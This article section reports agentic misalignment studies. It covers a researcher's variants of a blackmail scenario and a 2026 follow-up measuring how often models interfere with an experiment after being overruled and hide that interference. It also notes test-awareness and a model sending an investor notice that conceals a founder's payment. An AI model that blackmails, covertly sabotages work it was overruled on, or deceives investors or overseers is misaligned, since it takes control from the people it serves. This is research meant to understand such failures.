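One independent researcher's experiments suggest that the behaviour did not depend on a single finely tuned prompt. The researcher rewrote the scenario for Claude Opus 4, gradually removing details that seemed unrealistic or made misbehaviour easier to defend. No version produced consistently good behaviour. The experiments covered other misbehaviour as well as blackmail, so they do not confirm the 96% rate. They also started from Anthropic's scenario, and a search might have found variants that Claude handles well.

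### The 2026 follow-up

In July 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, a team that included several Anthropic researchers, published a new set of tests in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They again searched for scenarios in which models misbehaved, but they reported the search and its effects more carefully.

In one scenario, the model works as a research assistant at an AI company and has objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, but its manager has overruled it. The researchers fixed the scenario and ran it 20 times on each of 12 models, with an automated auditor playing the other parts. GPT-5.5 then judged whether the model had interfered with the experiment and whether it had told the team.

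| Model | Runs with unauthorised interference | Wilson 95% interval | Runs with hidden interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 of 20 | 76% to 99% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 | 43% to 82% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 20 | 22% to 61% | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 of 20 | 5% to 36% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 of 20 | 3% to 30% | 0 |

Lynch and colleagues say that 20 runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs but too few to rank the models. The intervals for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 overlap widely, which supports the second point. They also explain that the error bars cover only variation between runs, not mistakes by the judge.

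The intervals do not account for the search either. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they warn that a low rate for another model may only mean that they did not find the version that would affect it most. Gemini's 19 in 20 is therefore strong evidence about how it behaves in this scenario, but weak evidence that it is more dangerous than the other models. Tuning cannot fully explain the result, though, because the team also developed the scenario on Claude Opus 4.5, which never hid its interference in 20 runs.

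Luck is an even less likely explanation for the hidden interference. A model that did this 5% of the time would have less than a one in a billion chance of doing it in 11 or more of 20 runs. Besides Gemini 3.1 Pro, only Kimi K2.6 did it, in one run.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also remarked more often than any other model that it might be in a test, doing so in 12 of its 20 runs. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. Lynch and colleagues consider these numbers too small to show whether suspecting a test made any difference. They chose their main example from the runs where the model did not mention a test.

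A single transcript can mislead even when it is genuine. In another scenario, a company founder asks GPT-5.5 to send investors a notice that conceals a payment to himself. In the run that Lynch and colleagues present first, the model sends the notice. In a second run it refuses because the figures are misleading, and in a third it sends the notice but later warns the investors. A critic and a defender of GPT-5.5 could each cite a run that supports their view. The team published all its transcripts, including the 240 from the research-assistant scenario, so readers can check the other runs.

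The follow-up did not simply repeat the blackmail test, and repeating it would now be less informative. Anthropic has since trained its models in ways that reduced misbehaviour in scenarios of this kind, including ones unlike those used in training, so newer Claude models may be safer. But the original scenario and its code have been public since June 2025, so a low blackmail rate on the old prompt could also come from training on the test itself.
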